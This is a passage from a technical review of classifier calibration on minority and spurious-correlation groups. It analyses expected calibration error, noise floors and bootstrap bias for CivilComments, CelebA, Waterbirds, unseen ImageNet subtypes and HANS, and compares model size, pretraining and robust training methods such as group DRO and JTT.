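| Muslim | 247 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 6.1 (5.3 to 11.1) |
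| Black | 146 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 10.5 | 8.5 (7.7 to 18.0) |
| Gay or lesbian | 129 | 9.6 | 8.1 | 11.1 | 8.7 (7.5 to 16.6) |
| Jewish | 83 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 12.5 | 13.4 (9.6 to 20.5) |

The ECEs follow the 15-bin floor closely, and two are below it. If the comments were spread evenly over 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier would produce nearly the same ECEs. The bins are uneven, so the true floor is lower. Against the eight-bin floor, every group has an excess, from 1.3 points for comments that mention women to 5.3 points for comments that mention Jewish people. An excess in all eight groups would be hard to explain by chance, but the ranking of the groups reflects their sizes and error rates more than their calibration.

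Surana treats a group as significantly miscalibrated if the interval in the last column excludes zero, and all eight intervals do. This test doesn't work for ECE because the noise floor is at most about half a point for the background, which has many more comments, but several points for the identity groups. A group's ECE would therefore exceed the background's even if the classifier were perfectly calibrated on both. A better test would compare each group's ECE with a noise floor simulated from the classifier's own probabilities.

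The intervals also lie mostly above the estimates. For comments that mention Black people, the estimate is 8.5 points, but the interval runs from 7.7 to 18.0. Surana computed the intervals by bootstrap, drawing many new samples from the test comments with replacement and recomputing the ECE each time. The original sample already contains chance errors, and each new sample adds more with about the same variance. In a perfectly calibrated group, the average difference in each bin therefore grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$.

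This factor would raise the ECE from 9.5 points to 13.4, or about 12.4 after subtracting the background's 1.0. The middle of the interval is 12.9, close to what noise alone would give. For comments that mention Jewish people, noise alone would put the middle of the interval at about 19.4. The actual middle is 15.1, much closer to that group's estimate of 13.4. This group's miscalibration is therefore more likely to be real, but its size is very uncertain because the group has only 83 comments.

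The overall figures provide better evidence than the separate groups. Overall ECE is at most the weighted average of the ECEs of the parts. The background makes up 91.1% of the test set and has an ECE of 0.99 points, so it can contribute at most 0.90 of the overall 1.33 points. The other 1,783 comments must account for the rest, and their ECE as a single group is at least

$$\frac{1.33 - 0.911 \times 0.99}{0.089} \approx 4.8 \text{ points}$$

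The noise floor for a group of this size is about 2.4 points even with 15 equally filled bins, so DistilBERT appears to be miscalibrated on comments that mention identities.

Surana assigns each comment to the first identity it mentions, so the counts should sum to the 20,000 comments in the test set, but the eight groups and the background add up to 20,644. The evaluation may have counted some comments in several groups. If instead the groups are separate and the background is 644 comments smaller than stated, the conclusion still holds, but the lower bound falls from 4.8 to 3.8 points, with a floor of about 2.1.

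These bounds also fit the results of Hansen and colleagues better than a gap of 14 points would. They found a worst-group ECE of 6.5 points, with at least 1,690 test comments per group. Both studies used DistilBERT, though with different samples, training lengths and bins. An error of around 5 points on identity comments is consistent with both.

Neither study establishes the direction of the calibration error. Surana describes the classifier as overconfident on comments that mention identities. But if the 8.7 points for comments that mention white people are an ECE of confidence, the signed gap could be anywhere from −8.7 to +8.7. The error rate on this group is about 20 points higher than on the background, but the classifier may also be less confident on these comments, so the higher error rate alone doesn't show overconfidence.

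The fitted temperature of 1.0 left all these errors unchanged. Because 91% of the comments are background and the classifier is nearly calibrated on them, a different temperature would have improved the overall fit little. Surana also tried a separate decision threshold for each identity, chosen on validation data to bring its error rate closer to the background's. The excess error rate fell only from 19.9 to 19.7 points for comments that mention white people, and it rose from 9.3 to 11.2 points for those that mention Muslims. Even if the thresholds had narrowed these gaps, they would not have affected calibration, because they change the classifier's decisions but not its probabilities.

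### Errors on groups defined by the label

A classifier can have calibration errors of only a few points on attribute-defined groups and much larger errors on the label-defined groups inside them. In the full CelebA dataset, 2.1% of the men are blond. A classifier that gave every man a blond probability of zero would have a signed gap of 100 points on blond men, but its ECE on all men would be only 2.1 points, below the ResNet's worst-group ECE of 2.8. Ignoring blond men would add at most 0.86 points to both the overall ECE and the error rate. The ResNet has an overall ECE of 0.8 points and an error rate of 5.5%, so its published figures cannot rule out even this extreme case. We know from accuracy results, not calibration results, that real classifiers do find some blond men.

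For CivilComments, Surana reports the ERM classifier's mean probability of toxicity on non-toxic comments for each of three identities. Because these groups contain no toxic comments, each mean equals the group's ECE when ECE uses the probability of the positive class.

| Identity mentioned | ECE, all comments (points) | Positive-class ECE, non-toxic comments only (points) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 8.7 | 21.4 |
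| Gay or lesbian | 9.6 | 16.7 |
| Muslim | 7.1 | 14.7 |

The label-defined errors are roughly two to two and a half times as large, and here noise is not the explanation. But as with blond men, they don't show that the probabilities are wrong, and uncertain predictions were justified. Surana found that a random toxic comment scored higher than a random non-toxic one 94% of the time over the whole test set, but only 76% of the time among comments that mention white people.

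On toxic comments the error is probably larger still. Suppose that 30% of the comments that mention white people are toxic, close to the 30.7% in the data of Hansen and colleagues, and that the probabilities are right on average over all these comments. The excess probability on the non-toxic comments must then equal the shortfall on the toxic ones:

$$0.7 \times 21.4 = 0.3 \times \text{shortfall}$$

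This gives a shortfall of about 50 points, so toxic comments that mention white people would have a mean toxicity probability of about 50%. Any overconfidence would also tend to appear among these toxic comments, because toxic is the rarer label. On the non-toxic comments, many of the errors in the table are correct answers given with too little confidence.

Very confident errors on non-toxic comments were rare. ERM gave a toxicity probability above 90% to 0.5% of the non-toxic comments that mention white people or Muslims, and to none of those that mention gay or lesbian people. One of these comments described someone's skin as white and received a probability of 91%. The mean error of 21 points on non-toxic comments therefore comes mostly from moderate probabilities spread over many comments, rather than from confident errors like the one on the gull.

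### What accuracy reveals about waterbirds on land and blond men

None of the three studies above tested Waterbirds or used blond men as a group. Work on these minority groups usually reports accuracy. For example, *Importance Tempering* (Lu, Izzo and colleagues, 2022) gives ERM worst-group accuracies of 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA for a ResNet-50 trained with strong L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights.

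Two-class confidence lies between 50% and 100%, so a group with accuracy $a$ must have a signed gap between $50\% - a$ and $100\% - a$. The table gives these bounds for published ERM results, in percentages and percentage points.

| Dataset and training | Worst-group accuracy | Lowest possible gap | Highest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, one pass (Sagawa and colleagues) | 6.7 | +43.3 | +93.3 |
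| Waterbirds, 300 passes (Sagawa and colleagues) | 60.0 | −10.0 | +40.0 |
| Waterbirds, strong L2 (Lu and colleagues) | 63.7 | −13.7 | +36.3 |
| Waterbirds, best of 50 settings (Idrissi and colleagues) | 85.5 | −35.5 | +14.5 |
| CelebA, trained to convergence (Sagawa and colleagues) | 41.1 | +8.9 | +58.9 |
| CelebA, strong L2 (Lu and colleagues) | 47.8 | +2.2 | +52.2 |
| CelebA, best of 50 settings (Idrissi and colleagues) | 79.7 | −29.7 | +20.3 |

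The first row is the strongest evidence of a large gap on a minority group. After one pass through the Waterbirds training data, the classifier was overconfident on its worst group by at least 43 points, whatever its probabilities were. The two CelebA classifiers with accuracy below 50% must also have been overconfident, though perhaps only slightly. In the other four rows, accuracy alone doesn't determine whether the classifier was overconfident.

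Each range is 50 points wide, and training choices that hardly affect accuracy can move a classifier far within it. On Waterbirds, the classifiers in the second and third rows differ by less than 4 points in accuracy. But a penalty on large weights limits the size of the logits, whereas long training without one lets them grow, so the two classifiers could easily differ by 20 points in mean confidence. A less accurate classifier can even have a smaller gap. At 50% accuracy and 70% confidence the gap is 20 points, compared with 37 points at 60% accuracy and 97% confidence.

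A gap of 25 to 40 points is a reasonable guess for the classifier trained for 300 passes. Neither figure is a measurement, since the lower one comes from the normal model described earlier and the upper one from logits that grow without limit.

Measuring the gap would take almost no extra work. Anyone who computes accuracy on the 642 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds test set already has the classifier's probabilities for those images, and needs only their mean to calculate the signed gap. The same is true for the 180 blond men in the CelebA test set.

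The next table lists the measured ECEs in percentage points. The last column gives the worst-group ECE before and then after correction.

| Study and classifier | Group definition | Average ECE | Worst-group ECE | Effect of correction on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and colleagues, DistilBERT on CivilComments | 13 attribute-defined groups | 2.1 | 6.5 | Temperature: 6.5 to 4.4; isotonic: 6.5 to 3.2 |
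| Hansen and colleagues, ViT on CelebA | 18 attribute-defined groups | 1.6 | 6.9 | Temperature: 6.9 to 7.2; isotonic: 6.9 to 5.7 |
| Hansen and colleagues, ResNet-50 on CelebA | 18 attribute-defined groups | 0.8 | 2.8 | Temperature: 2.8 to 4.6; isotonic: 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Futami and Ishida, ResNet on CelebA | 18 attribute-defined groups | 1.0 | 3.4 | Temperature: 3.4 to 4.8 |
| Surana, DistilBERT on CivilComments | 8 attribute-defined groups | 1.3 | 14.4 (83 comments) | Temperature: no change |
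| Surana, same classifier | Non-toxic comments for 3 identities, label-defined | 1.3 | 21.4 | Temperature: no change |

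## Whether larger or pretrained models close the gap

Making a network larger doesn't reliably reduce its overconfidence on rare examples. Pretraining has reduced it but not eliminated it. In image networks trained from scratch, doubling the number of parameters made no clear difference. Pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, cut the calibration gap by a third. The best evidence that size helps comes from language models, where one developer's 4-billion-parameter model was far better calibrated than its 0.8-billion-parameter model on a test designed to make a shortcut fail. None of these experiments measured the gap on waterbirds on land or on blond men.

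Most comparisons between models change several things at once, such as the number of parameters, the architecture (how the network arranges its parameters into layers), and pretraining (training on other data, usually much more of it, before the task itself). On CelebA, for example, Hansen and colleagues found a higher worst-group ECE for a pretrained ViT than for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but the models differed in both architecture and pretraining, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of either.

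### Model size and errors on the worst group

The worry that larger models do worse on minority groups comes from experiments on accuracy. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied overparameterised models, which have more than enough parameters to classify every training example correctly. They weighted each example by the inverse of its group's share of the data, so all four groups counted equally in the training loss.

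The CelebA models were 10-layer ResNets that differed only in width, from 1 to 96. The Waterbirds models were logistic regressions fitted to random combinations of a fixed pretrained network's outputs for each image, with the number of combinations ranging from 1 to 10,000.

| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
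| CelebA | Widest networks | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Models with zero training error | 0% | 42.4% at best |

When training used weighting, larger models had lower average test error on both datasets but higher worst-group error. Under ordinary training (ERM), worst-group error was high at every size, so larger models lost the benefit of the weighting. The experiment does not show that size makes an ordinarily trained classifier worse.

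For linear models there is a mathematical reason. Once a model can separate the training data, weighted and unweighted logistic regression converge to the same maximum-margin classifier, so the example weights stop mattering. This classifier needs the smallest parameters of any that fit the data, which favours memorising a few minority examples over memorising every example on which a noisy core feature fails.

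The effect of size also depends on how balanced the groups are in the training data. In a simulation with 3,000 examples, larger models did worse on the minority when it made up 10% of the data, but better when all the groups were the same size. Sagawa and colleagues found the same reversal on real images when they discarded majority examples until the groups were equal in size. On CelebA this left 3.4% of the training data, yet a large network reached a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with weighting.

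These error rates only partly determine calibration. The widest CelebA networks were less than 40% accurate on their worst group, so they must have been overconfident on it by at least 10 points. The network of width 1 was 74.4% accurate, so its confidence could have been anywhere from 24.4 points below its accuracy to 25.6 points above it. The small network could therefore have been the more overconfident of the two. That is unlikely, because networks trained to zero error tend to have confidence close to 100%, but the experiment didn't test this.

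The theory does not cover calibration, because confidence depends on the length of a classifier's weights, and the theory fixes that length at one and describes only their direction.

In more recent experiments, errors did not grow with model size. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) found almost the same accuracy for a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 on kinds of object that were missing from the training data. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) found that larger language models made far fewer errors on sentences where a shortcut fails. Neither study tested weighted training, so they don't contradict the 2020 result. They are more useful here because they also measured calibration.

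### Unseen kinds of a familiar class

Su and colleagues trained classifiers on broad categories, such as "dog" or "vegetable", using only some of the subtypes in each category. They then tested each classifier on new images of those subtypes and on images of subtypes left out of training, such as another breed of dog, for which the correct label was still "dog".

Their largest dataset, ImageNet-25, has 25 categories, with 383 subtypes in training and 3,872 held out. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 are smaller ImageNet datasets in which each category has two subtypes for training and two held out. In iNaturalist-25, the categories are biological orders and the subtypes are 6,854 species, half of them held out. They also ran a check on low-resolution images from CIFAR-100.

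An unseen subtype differs from a broken spurious correlation. A forest behind a gull is direct evidence for the wrong answer, while an unfamiliar breed of dog may only offer less evidence for the right one. The Waterbirds training set also contains 56 waterbirds on land, while an unseen subtype has no training examples. The experiment with unseen subtypes is easier to interpret in one respect, because every category appears equally often among the unseen images. The group therefore isn't defined by a label, and a large gap on it can't be explained by a calibrated classifier's uncertainty about a rare label.

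The table gives ImageNet-25 results for networks trained from scratch, in percentages and percentage points. The last column is Su and colleagues' calibration gap, the ECE on unseen subtypes minus the ECE on seen ones.

| Architecture | Accuracy, seen / unseen | Confidence, seen / unseen | ECE, seen / unseen | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 80.7 / 51.3 | 82.8 / 72.7 | 2.1 / 21.4 | 19.3 |
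| ResNet-18 | 90.0 / 60.0 | 92.6 / 81.2 | 2.6 / 21.2 | 18.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 91.0 / 60.7 | 93.4 / 82.3 | 2.5 / 21.7 | 19.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.1 / 50.1 | 92.5 / 83.9 | 8.4 / 33.8 | 25.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 91.3 / 61.3 | 95.4 / 86.7 | 4.1 / 25.4 | 21.3 |

In all five networks, accuracy fell by about 30 points but confidence fell by only about 10. The resulting overconfidence is far too large to be noise, because a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE below 2 points on 7,500 unseen test images.

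ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are the most closely matched pair for judging the effect of size, because they belong to the same family and Su and colleagues trained both with the same optimiser. ResNet-50 has roughly 24 million parameters, about twice as many as ResNet-18. Its calibration gap was slightly larger on all four of the main datasets: 19.2 points against 18.6 on ImageNet-25, 23.1 against 21.0 on Living-17, 22.1 against 22.0 on Nonliving-26, and 9.0 against 8.5 on iNaturalist-25.

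These differences are too small to show that size hurts, but there is no sign that it helps either. On the 1,700 unseen images of Living-17, each accuracy alone has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the published figures come from a single training run per network. ResNet-50 also differs from ResNet-18 in its building block as well as its size, and a twofold difference in size is small compared with the range of models in use.

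Of the experiments described here, only the width experiment on CelebA varies the size of a trained network and nothing else. It measured errors, not calibration.

The newer networks in the table are not always larger. AlexNet, from 2012, has more than twice as many parameters as ResNet-50. ViT-B/16, a transformer that treats an image as a sequence of small patches, had the largest gap on ImageNet-25 and Living-17. ConvNeXt-T, a recent convolutional network, had the largest gap on Nonliving-26, by 0.3 points.

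The results from Su and colleagues do not show that transformers are inherently worse calibrated. ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T failed to train with the optimiser used for the other networks, so the researchers used a different one, with other learning rates and regularisation. The ViT was also less accurate than the ResNets, even on seen subtypes.

Comparing ConvNeXt-T with ResNet-50 at least keeps size and accuracy similar. On ImageNet-25, their accuracies on unseen subtypes are within a point of each other, but ConvNeXt-T's confidence is 4.4 points higher. Temperature scaling removes much of this difference, bringing their calibration gaps to 16.9 and 16.4 points, and reduces the ViT's gap from 25.4 to 19.3. So part of the apparent effect of architecture is general overconfidence, which ordinary temperature scaling can correct.

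A model with a small calibration gap can still be poorly calibrated on unseen subtypes, because the gap is the error on unseen subtypes minus the error on seen ones. On iNaturalist-25, the ViT has a smaller gap than ResNet-50 (7.2 points against 9.0) but a higher ECE on unseen subtypes (29.0 points against 19.3), because it is already badly calibrated on seen ones. AlexNet, the oldest network, has the lowest ECE on unseen subtypes, at 9.1 points.

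Temperature scaling fitted on seen subtypes lowered ResNet-50's ECE on unseen subtypes from 21.7 to 17.8 points on ImageNet-25 and from 19.3 to 8.3 points on iNaturalist-25. The calibration gap remained between 6.9 and 17.4 points. Vector scaling, which adjusts each class separately, did better than temperature scaling on ImageNet-25 but worse on the other three datasets. On Living-17, the ECE on unseen subtypes was 25.3 points after vector scaling, compared with 19.6 after temperature scaling.

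As a diagnostic, Su and colleagues also fitted a temperature using the labels of the unseen subtypes. It was about 2 to 3, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 for seen subtypes. It reduced the ECE on unseen subtypes to between 2 and 5 points but raised the ECE on seen subtypes to about 10 points. To use it, a practitioner would need to know which images show an unseen subtype.

To test whether confidence always falls more slowly than accuracy when a classifier is given unfamiliar images, Su and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, to images of seen subtypes. They compared confidence on the corrupted images with confidence on unseen subtypes at the same loss of accuracy, estimating the former from each corruption's results at five levels of severity.

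Corruption lowered ResNet-50's confidence by an average of 17.3 points across the four datasets, while unseen subtypes lowered it by 9.9. Corruption had the larger effect on every dataset, although the iNaturalist-25 average includes only three corruptions because most of the others reduced accuracy too much even at their mildest.

A photograph of a waterbird in front of a forest is ordinary and sharp, so in this respect it resembles an unseen subtype more than a damaged image. Even if a model handles blurred or noisy images well, its confidence may therefore not fall when a spurious correlation breaks.

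The number of subtypes in training had a much clearer effect than the size of the network. On ImageNet-25, the classifier learned "dog" from 117 subtypes, and its ECE on unseen dogs was 2.2 points. It learned "big cat" from three subtypes, and on unseen big cats its accuracy was 5.3% and its ECE was 80.6 points.

Categories with many subtypes might differ in other ways, so Su and colleagues also varied the number of subtypes while keeping the number of images per category fixed. Going from one subtype to four reduced the calibration gap from 30.6 to 22.6 points. On unseen subtypes, accuracy improved more than calibration, rising from 26.1% to 45.8% while ECE fell by only 6.7 points. If nearly all the miscalibration was overconfidence, confidence must have risen by about 13 points.

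### The effect of pretraining

A network pretrained on more varied images might handle unfamiliar subtypes better. Su and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-50 pretrained on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. They froze its layers, trained a new final layer on ImageNet-25, and compared the resulting model with the ResNet-50 trained from scratch.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet-25 | From scratch | Pretrained and frozen |
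|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy on unseen subtypes (points) | 30.3 | 28.0 |
| Fall in confidence on unseen subtypes (points) | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| Calibration gap (points) | 19.2 | 12.8 |

Pretraining narrowed the gap mainly because confidence fell further on unseen subtypes, while accuracy fell by nearly as much as in the network trained from scratch. The pretrained network's features also separated unseen subtypes from seen ones more clearly. Su and colleagues measured each image's distance from the nearest class centre in the network's features, then compared random pairs of one unseen-subtype and one seen-subtype image. The unseen-subtype image was farther away in 75% of pairs with the pretrained network and in 45%, slightly worse than chance, with the network trained from scratch.

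The networks in both columns have the same architecture and number of parameters, but only one was trained with frozen layers. A separate check suggests that freezing had little to do with the improvement. On Living-17 and Nonliving-26, Su and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the subtypes, then froze it and fitted a final layer for the categories, without adding outside data. This changed the calibration gap by less than half a point. However, the same procedure reduced the gap by 5.4 points for the ViT on Nonliving-26, so it can affect the gap, and the check did not include ImageNet-25.

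If freezing isn't the explanation, the extra data probably is. The 383 subtypes used to train on ImageNet-25 are all among the 1,000 pretraining classes, so pretraining added 617 other classes. Some current models are pretrained on far more data, including hundreds of millions of captioned images. The experiment doesn't show whether pretraining on that scale would close the remaining 12.8-point gap.

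How much of the improvement would carry over to Waterbirds is also uncertain. Pretraining could shrink the gap on waterbirds on land by providing better features for recognising birds, but it also provides good features for recognising forests and lakes. In the Waterbirds experiment on model size, the larger classifiers used features from a pretrained network and still had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%.

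### Language models on HANS

HANS tests models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models often take the shortcut of answering yes whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first. HANS includes sentence pairs on which this shortcut fails. For example, "The nurse behind the pilots laughed" does not imply "The pilots laughed", although the second sentence appears word for word in the first.

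Delaunay tested five models that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of generating text. Their developers fine-tuned them from Qwen3.5, a family of pretrained language models. The HANS sample had 300 sentence pairs, or 150 for the largest model. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs, where the second sentence follows from the first, and the wrong answer for the rest.

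The table gives percentages and percentage points. ECE covers the whole sample. The last column, calculated from accuracy, shows how large the signed gap could be on the half where the shortcut fails. It assumes that all the errors are in that half and that the model is 100% confident.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | Highest possible gap where the shortcut fails |
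|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tev1 (Together AI) | 0.8 billion | 66.3 | 21.3 | 4.2 | +67.3 |
| Tev1 (Together AI) | 4 billion | 93.3 | 3.0 | 2.9 | +13.3 |
| Nimble (Bespoke Labs) | 9 billion | 89.3 | 8.7 | 3.4 | +21.3 |
| Clef-Flash (Cloudflare) | 9 billion | 92.3 | 7.5 | 1.7 | +15.3 |
| Clef (Cloudflare) | 27 billion | 94.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | +12.0 |

The smallest model was fairly well calibrated on e-SNLI, a more ordinary set of inference questions, with an ECE of 3.7 points, but it was overconfident on HANS. Its mean confidence on HANS was 87.6% and its accuracy 66.3%, a signed gap of +21.3 points. Its ECE on HANS was the same size, so overconfidence accounts for essentially all of its miscalibration there.

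Calibration improved with size within both the Tev1 and Clef families. The ECE of Tev1 fell from 21.3 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 3.0 at 4 billion, and that of Clef fell from 7.5 at 9 billion to 3.2 at 27 billion. Comparisons between families are less fair because different developers trained the models differently. The 4-billion-parameter Tev1, for example, was better calibrated than the 9-billion-parameter Clef and Nimble, the latter of which had an ECE of 8.7 points.

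The improvement in Tev1 must extend to the half of the sample where the shortcut fails. The smaller model's signed gap of 21.3 points is the average over two equal halves, so at least one half has a gap at least that large. That half is almost certainly the one where the shortcut fails, because Delaunay found the errors concentrated there. The larger model's gap on that half can't exceed 13.3 points.

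Size may not be the reason for these differences. The two Tev1 models share a developer and a model family, but each started from its own pretrained Qwen3.5 model, and better pretraining may have contributed as much as the additional parameters. HANS has been public since 2019, so some of its sentences may have been in the pretraining data, which would favour models large enough to memorise them. In the Clef comparison, the larger model also ran at lower numerical precision and on half as many examples.

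The samples are too small to rank the better models. At 93% accuracy on 300 examples, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 2.6 points if its predictions filled the five usable bins evenly. The 4-billion-parameter Tev1's ECE of 3.0 points could therefore be noise.

Temperature scaling appears to work very well on HANS, reducing the smallest model's ECE from 21.3 to 4.2 points. Delaunay used five-fold cross-fitting, which fits the temperature on four fifths of the data, applies it to the remaining fifth, and repeats this for each fifth.

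The results imply that the temperature for each test set was fitted on data from that same set. On a third set, of invented emergency-room cases, the 27-billion-parameter Clef made no errors, and temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 9.1 points to exactly zero. This happens when the model makes no errors on the fitting data, and it would have made some if those data had included HANS or e-SNLI.

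The HANS temperatures therefore relied on labelled examples in which the shortcut fails, and someone with only ordinary inference data could not have found these temperatures. On e-SNLI, the smallest model was slightly underconfident, with 84.8% confidence and 86.3% accuracy. A temperature fitted there would probably have been close to 1 or below it, and would not have reduced the model's overconfidence on HANS.

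The ECE after scaling could also be low because overconfidence on one half cancels underconfidence on the other. If all 101 of the smallest model's mistakes are in the half where the shortcut fails, its accuracy is 33% there and 100% on the other half. A confidence of about 66% on both would then be 33 points too high where the shortcut fails and 34 points too low on the other half.

For language models, the method used to obtain a probability can matter as much as model size. Delaunay also tested Gemma4-8B, a general-purpose model from Google, in two ways. Using the probabilities the model assigned to the first token of its answer gave an accuracy of 81.0% and an ECE of 14.4 points. Having the model write its answer and probabilities as text gave an accuracy of 54.0% and an ECE of 37.8 points, on a sample half the size.

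### Subgroups in fine-tuned and image–text models

Overfitting during fine-tuning could also make a large pretrained model overconfident on rare groups. If so, training fewer of its parameters might help. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, provide some evidence by comparing full fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that freezes the pretrained weights and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA learns

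$$\Delta W \approx BA$$

where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times k$, and $r$ is small. If the matrix has 4,096 rows and columns and $r$ is 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This keeps the size of the model and its pretraining fixed while greatly reducing what fine-tuning can change.

Ding and colleagues fine-tuned two 2023 language models, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, to detect hate speech, and two pretrained image transformers to classify faces. LoRA, which trains fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, brought no visible calibration benefit. The two methods had similar calibration overall and on the subgroups with the highest ECE in the hate-speech data on religion, but LoRA's probabilities tended to cluster nearer 0 and 1, which the researchers read as a sign of overconfidence.

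This is only indirect evidence about spurious correlations. Each subgroup includes all texts with a given attribute, such as being about a particular religion, and not just those where an association between religion and hatefulness fails. The religion data are also limited, since only a fifth of the 6,081 texts were used for evaluation, and these were divided among several religions. Every model was pretrained, so the experiment can't show what pretraining contributed.

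*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal et al., 2026) examines a shortcut in medical images using a model pretrained on images and text. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. MedCLIP is a medical version of CLIP, which learns to give matching images and descriptions similar internal representations. Pedersen and colleagues froze MedCLIP's image network, a ResNet-50, and trained a linear classifier on its output to detect collapsed lungs.

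The classifier was overconfident on X-rays both with and without drains, and its calibration curve was slightly better for those with drains. Pretraining on images and text evidently didn't guarantee good calibration. The study includes no matching network without that pretraining, so it can't show whether calibration would have been worse without it. It also reports calibration as curves, without ECE values.

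The drain labels are unreliable too. For patients without a collapsed lung, the labels came from another classifier, and when Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images labeled "no drain" by eye, they found drains in three. Even with perfect labels, a curve for all X-rays without drains would mostly reflect patients without a collapsed lung. The shortcut is most dangerous for patients with a collapsed lung and no drain, who account for only 973 of the 13,410 test images without drains (7.3%).

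## What robust training does to the gap

Training that gives rare groups more weight raises accuracy on those groups, which limits how overconfident the classifier can be on them. On CelebA, for example, it cuts the largest possible gap on any label-defined group from 37 points to 11. But it often worsens calibration on data with the natural mix of groups. Recalibrating afterwards has fixed this on some datasets but not on others.

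### What each method changes

**Group reweighting** keeps the ordinary loss but multiplies each example's term by a weight. With $N$ training examples, $G$ groups and $n_g$ examples in group $g$, the weight is

$$w_g = \frac{N}{G\,n_g}$$

In Waterbirds, each waterbird on land then counts 21.4 times and each landbird on land 0.34 times, so all four groups have the same total weight.

Group DRO gives each group a weight $q_g$ and adjusts it during training. After each batch, the algorithm multiplies $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta L_g)$, where $L_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ is a small step size. It then rescales the weights to sum to one. If one group's loss stays 1.0 above another's and $\eta$ is 0.001, the ratio of their weights grows by a factor of 2.7 every 1,000 batches. A hard group can therefore end up with much more than an equal share of the total weight.

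**CVaR DRO** does something similar without group labels, by concentrating on whichever individual examples have the highest losses.

**Just Train Twice** (JTT) also needs no group labels in training. It trains an ordinary classifier, then trains a second one with extra weight on the training examples the first got wrong. Suppose the first classifier misclassifies 40 of the 56 waterbirds on land and none of the landbirds on land, and each misclassified example gets a weight of 50 instead of 1. The waterbirds on land have a total weight of 2,016, compared with 3,498 for the landbirds on land. These totals are close to balanced only by luck, because their ratio depends on the first classifier's errors and the chosen weight.

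**Last-layer retraining** takes a network trained with ERM, keeps its features fixed, and refits only the last layer on held-out data with equal numbers from each group. The best-known version is deep feature reweighting (DFR).

### The effect of balancing on log-odds

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, split a classifier's probability into a part due to the core features, a part due to the attribute and a part due to the class frequencies. For two classes, with $c$ for the bird's own features and $b$ for the background, the split becomes a sum of log-odds:

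$$\log\frac{P(\text{waterbird}\mid c,b)}{P(\text{landbird}\mid c,b)} = \log\frac{P(c\mid \text{waterbird})}{P(c\mid \text{landbird})} + \log\frac{P(b\mid \text{waterbird},c)}{P(b\mid \text{landbird},c)} + \log\frac{P(\text{waterbird})}{P(\text{landbird})}$$

For a land background in the Waterbirds training set, the attribute term is −2.94 and the class term is −1.20. Together they make up the −4.13 that the evidence from the bird must outweigh when a waterbird appears on land. When all four groups have equal weight, both terms are zero and only the evidence from the bird remains.

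The features of the gull in a forest favour waterbird by 10 to 1. A classifier calibrated on the training mix gives the gull a 14% probability of being a waterbird, while one calibrated on balanced groups gives it 91%. The second classifier is right about the gull, but only 14% of land images with equally strong evidence in the training mix show waterbirds, so 91% is 77 points too high for that group of images.

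The table uses the earlier normal model of the evidence from the bird to show the effect across whole groups. It assumes that the bird alone would allow 95% accuracy on equally common classes. The rows differ only in which of the last two terms the classifier keeps.

| Terms kept | Accuracy, waterbirds on land | Mean confidence there | Signed gap (points) | Accuracy, training mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
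| Attribute and class | 65.1% | 85.7% | +20.6 | 98.6% |
| Class only | 90.0% | 92.3% | +2.3 | 96.0% |
| Neither (balanced groups) | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0 | 95.0% |

Balancing completely closes the gap for waterbirds on land but lowers accuracy on the training mix by 3.6 points. It also worsens calibration, although the usual ECE would miss this here. On land images in the training mix, the balanced classifier's "waterbird" answers have a mean confidence of 79% but are right only 23% of the time, because so few of these images show waterbirds. Its "landbird" answers are slightly underconfident and far more numerous, so the two errors cancel at every confidence level. An ECE based on the probability of waterbird does reveal the problem, because the average waterbird probability on land images is 8.8%, but only 1.6% of them show waterbirds.

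Some such loss is unavoidable. The balanced classifier gives waterbirds the same average score on both backgrounds, and does the same for landbirds. A theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues implies that an imperfect classifier that does this cannot also be calibrated within each background when the backgrounds contain different shares of waterbirds.

This account assumes that robust training does not change the evidence from the bird. An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests this is roughly true. They balanced the training of the features and of the final classifier separately. On datasets dominated by spurious correlations, balancing the classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while balancing the features lowered it by 0.3. The account does not cover networks large enough to memorise their training set, because weighting the training examples has little effect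 on them.

### Average calibration across methods

Yang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, using pretrained ResNet-50 networks for most images and BERT for most text. For each method they tried 16 random combinations of settings and repeated the best one with three random seeds. The results below come from their most favourable case, in which they had group labels and chose models by worst-group accuracy on the test set, so the accuracies are optimistic. Each cell gives average accuracy / worst-group accuracy / ECE, with accuracies in percentages and ECE in percentage points.

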